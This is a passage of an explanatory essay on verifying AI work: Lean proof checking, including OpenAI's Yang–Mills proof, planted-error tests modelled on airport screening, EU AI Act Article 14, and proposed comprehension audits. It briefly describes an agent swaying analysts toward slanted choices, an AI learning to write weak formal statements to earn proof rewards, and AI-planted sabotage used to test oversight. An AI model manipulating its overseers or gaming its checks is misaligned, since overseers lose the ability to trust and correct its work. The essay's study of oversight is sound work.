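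A warden of this kind also looks for manipulation rather than mistakes. The Greenfields agent swayed analysts with honest reasons for defensible options, so a warden might have found nothing to report. A warden strict enough to object to honest arguments would also warn people about much of the good advice they receive.

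## Checks that do not rest on a reviewer's impression

Even with a warden's help, someone has to decide whether an AI's work seems sound. To rely less on that impression, organisations can have a computer verify the work itself. They can also test the overseers by planting errors for them to find or questioning them about what they approved.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof as code. The software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from results it has already checked, so an AI's persuasiveness has no effect on whether a proof passes. By contrast, the organiser who reviewed an AI's conference schedule could check only a random sample of the requirements and could make a mistake on any of them.

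In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof, checked in Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts then examined the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 25 November that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question for people was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Earlier that month, Douglas and colleagues had been checking that the definitions and problem statements in the code matched the standard ones, and that the code matched the argument written for people.

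The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean could not have detected this, because it checks only whether the steps of a proof are valid.

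Few people could have done this checking. One committee member had experience of similar work, since Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had translated a simpler quantum field theory and its axioms into Lean that March. A reader without such experience may think "checked in Lean" covers everything in the announcement. The committee had therefore held back OpenAI's material while it worked, which caused controversy. It still favours a short hold, so that a result is published with an account of what it establishes, but thinks the physics community should decide the policy. For now it releases everything it receives and marks it as unassessed.

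Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, shows how easily a theorem can be mistranslated into a formal statement. By Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. The obvious translation uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The translated statement is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

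Nobody could prove that version, so trying to prove it exposes this kind of mistake. A proof is therefore some evidence that the statement is right. But a statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended one, as with OpenAI's first formal test. An AI rewarded for completed proofs could learn to write weak statements, and whoever reads the statements would have to catch them.

Sometimes the code does not cover the paper's main result. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed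 that the code proved the conjecture.

The checker still greatly reduces how much people have to read. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how a company's AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a result that originally took about 100 mathematicians some 15,000 pages. Reading all the code at 360 lines an hour, the pace of the developers who reviewed small programs, would take about 120,000 hours. According to a post on Xena, the definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines, which would take about 16 hours to read at the same pace. Mathematics this difficult would surely take longer, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

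Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to provide access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof, so the checker needs some scrutiny too.

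People already use mechanical verification to check AI work that few could judge unaided, but only where someone can state exactly what the work should achieve. For the program that was meant to open files only from "safedir", a developer might specify that every path must begin with that name. The faulty program would satisfy this specification, and a valid proof would confirm that it does, even though the program also opens files in "safedir-private". For the Greenfields analysts, no specification could have settled whether the board cared more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost.

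### Planted errors

Where nobody can write a specification, people still have to look for mistakes, and an organisation can measure how many they find. Airports do this with the officers who screen baggage. Real bombs are so rare that it is hard to tell from an officer's ordinary record whether they would spot one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the officer flags the bag, and gives them feedback.

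At one airport, screening officers caught 88 per cent of the false threats used to test them, and earlier studies reported rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. At many airports, EU rules require officers whose catch rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. The false threats also help keep officers alert. When threats are rare, people miss a larger share of them because they become more reluctant to flag anything.

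The same method would work for a reviewer of AI output. Suppose an organisation plants 50 errors and the reviewer catches 35. The estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{50}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.13,$$

or roughly 57 to 83 per cent. That is precise enough for some decisions. If the reviewer's false alarm rate is 10 per cent, rejecting whatever they flag improves accuracy until the AI is right about 85 per cent of the time at the low end of the interval, or 89 per cent at the high end.

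A catch rate based on 50 planted errors is not precise enough to show whether a reviewer is getting worse. If a reviewer catches 35 of the first 50 and 30 of the next 50, the ten-point fall could easily be chance. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many planted errors.

Planting more errors among the same number of outputs would help, but it would make the test less like ordinary work. With one planted error in every 50 outputs, a reviewer has to read 2,500 outputs to encounter 50 planted errors. At 42 minutes per output, the average for developers who reviewed small programs without AI, that takes 1,750 hours, close to a year's full-time work. An organisation can get an answer sooner by pooling results across a team, but the pooled result may hide one careless member. The organisation also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss, or they will damage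 the product.

The false alarm rate is harder to measure. An output with no planted error may contain a real one, so someone has to investigate each flag before counting it as false.

The main objection is that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Suppose the reviewer who caught 35 of 50 planted errors also found 14 real ones. These results don't show how many real errors the reviewer missed. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, there were about 20 real errors ($14/0.7$) and the reviewer missed about 6. If the reviewer catches only 20 per cent of real errors, there were about 70 ($14/0.2$) and the reviewer missed about 56.

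Some evidence of this problem comes from airports. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate a sample of the false threats. The officers judged 34 per cent unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Officers could learn to look for signs of a planted image instead of weapons. They judged only 8 per cent of the threats unrealistic when the software put them inside a bag, compared with 65 per cent when it put them among loose items in a tray. Planted bugs might likewise stand out less in a long and complicated program than in a short one.

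Planted errors may also differ from the errors that remain in an AI's work. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave those they miss, but people can only plant errors they recognise. The raters of teaching videos caught large planted errors about twice as often as small ones, so an organisation can make its reviewers look more skilled by planting larger errors.

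A fairer test would use copies of real errors that surfaced only after someone had approved the work. An AI could also plant the errors. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI to sabotage research and see whether a company's oversight catches the sabotage. The proposal mostly concerns automated oversight, but human reviewers could take the same test. An AI might plant subtler errors than the experimenters could devise, though the experimenters would have to trust its account of where it had put them.

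Experimenters have already used planted errors to study AI oversight, as in the trials with physicians and Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. With over a thousand testers, Anthropic could estimate the group's refusal rate to within about two percentage points. But each tester saw only one such command, so Anthropic can't tell from the results which testers are careful. Identifying them would take a continuing programme like the one at airports.

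### What Article 14 requires

European law already asks overseers to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, quoted in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024), requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, effectively while the systems are in use. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which analyses the text as it stood shortly before final adoption, developers must make it possible for overseers to keep this tendency in mind. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

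Knowing that AI can be wrong is a weak safeguard. The physicians in Qazi's study had been trained to evaluate AI output, but wrong AI advice still lowered their scores. The crowdworkers in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study saw a warning on every display, but many still followed the AI's wrong verdicts.

How much Article 14 achieves will therefore depend on how regulators test for compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two approaches. An inspector could use a checklist to check, for example, whether overseers know about their tendency to trust AI too much and whether the system has a stop button. This takes few resources, but Qazi's physicians would probably have passed. Or the inspector could watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The test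 would use planted errors. It would take far more resources, and someone would have to choose a minimum catch rate, as aviation regulators have done for baggage screening.

Article 14 probably does not cover most of the coding agents that AI companies use in their own research. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, it also does not specify how well an overseer must understand the system.

### Examining people on what they approved

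In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that people must keep a minimum level of understanding to oversee AI. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, below which oversight continues in name only. They worry that people's results improve with AI while their ability to explain, verify or intervene declines, and they propose to test for this by regularly checking what people understand without AI help.

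A single threshold of understanding is unlikely to suit everyone. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why. A manager who decides whether to release a model needs to know what its tests showed, while the engineer who maintains its training code needs to know how that code fails.

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which turn Lin's idea into a procedure for AI companies and set different standards for different parts of the work. Independent expert auditors select a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution can include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for it, however much of it AI did.

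The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of hasty review, such as few comments on the code. They study each contribution before telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles a doctoral thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They have to show what they understood when they approved the work and identify anything they learned later.

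| Standard | What it covers | What contributors must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, how they did the work | Thorough knowledge, including why they made the main choices |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Good knowledge and reasonable care |
| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry as a whole understands |

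A team can meet the limited standard even if nobody fully understands how a large neural network works. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

Auditors can award a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the company must stop work on the contribution and pause any release that depends on it until the team shows adequate understanding. If failures recur, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. An appeal does not lift the pause. Individuals face no disciplinary action, which should make it easier for them to admit what they don't know.

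The audits can afford to examine only a sample because they aim to detect a general loss of understanding. If a team does not understand a quarter of its contributions, the chance that 17 random audits include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^{17} \approx 0.99.$$

If the share is 5 per cent, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. A clean record does not rule out frequent failures, since 17 passes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure.

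Such questions would have exposed the two designers in Ma's study who handed in complete notebooks they did not understand. A manager who saw only the notebooks could have approved them. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate their method with fictional audits drafted by Claude Fable. In one, a team answers well on the overall design and fails only on a follow-up question.

I think the strongest objection is that people can understand a decision and still have deferred to the AI when they made it. Many of the Greenfields analysts could have explained why they compared farms as they did, because the agent had supplied the arguments. Under the rubric, "errors of scientific judgment are not comprehension failures", so a team that understood a slanted choice of method could pass. Auditors would do better to ask what the alternatives were and how each would have changed the result. The rubric covers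 trade-offs, so these questions would fit within it.

The auditors have their own reasons to defer. They may use AI to prepare, and when a contribution consists of hundreds of code changes, they have a strong incentive to rely on its summary. Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to justify their opinions from their own understanding and want a review board to watch for over-reliance. Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access to its models. To remedy this, Bodkin and colleagues prefer compulsory external audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor.

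They also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff check more carefully, though making pilots more accountable did not significantly improve their performance.

Regulators already examine some operators of dangerous technology, including nuclear reactor operators, but nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. The proposed pilot would consist of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. Two external auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours on it over about three months, and company staff would spend roughly 150 hours. The auditors could not halt any work during the pilot. If they found few gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot would not show which. One way to find out would be to examine a few people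 on work they had no part in and see whether they fail.
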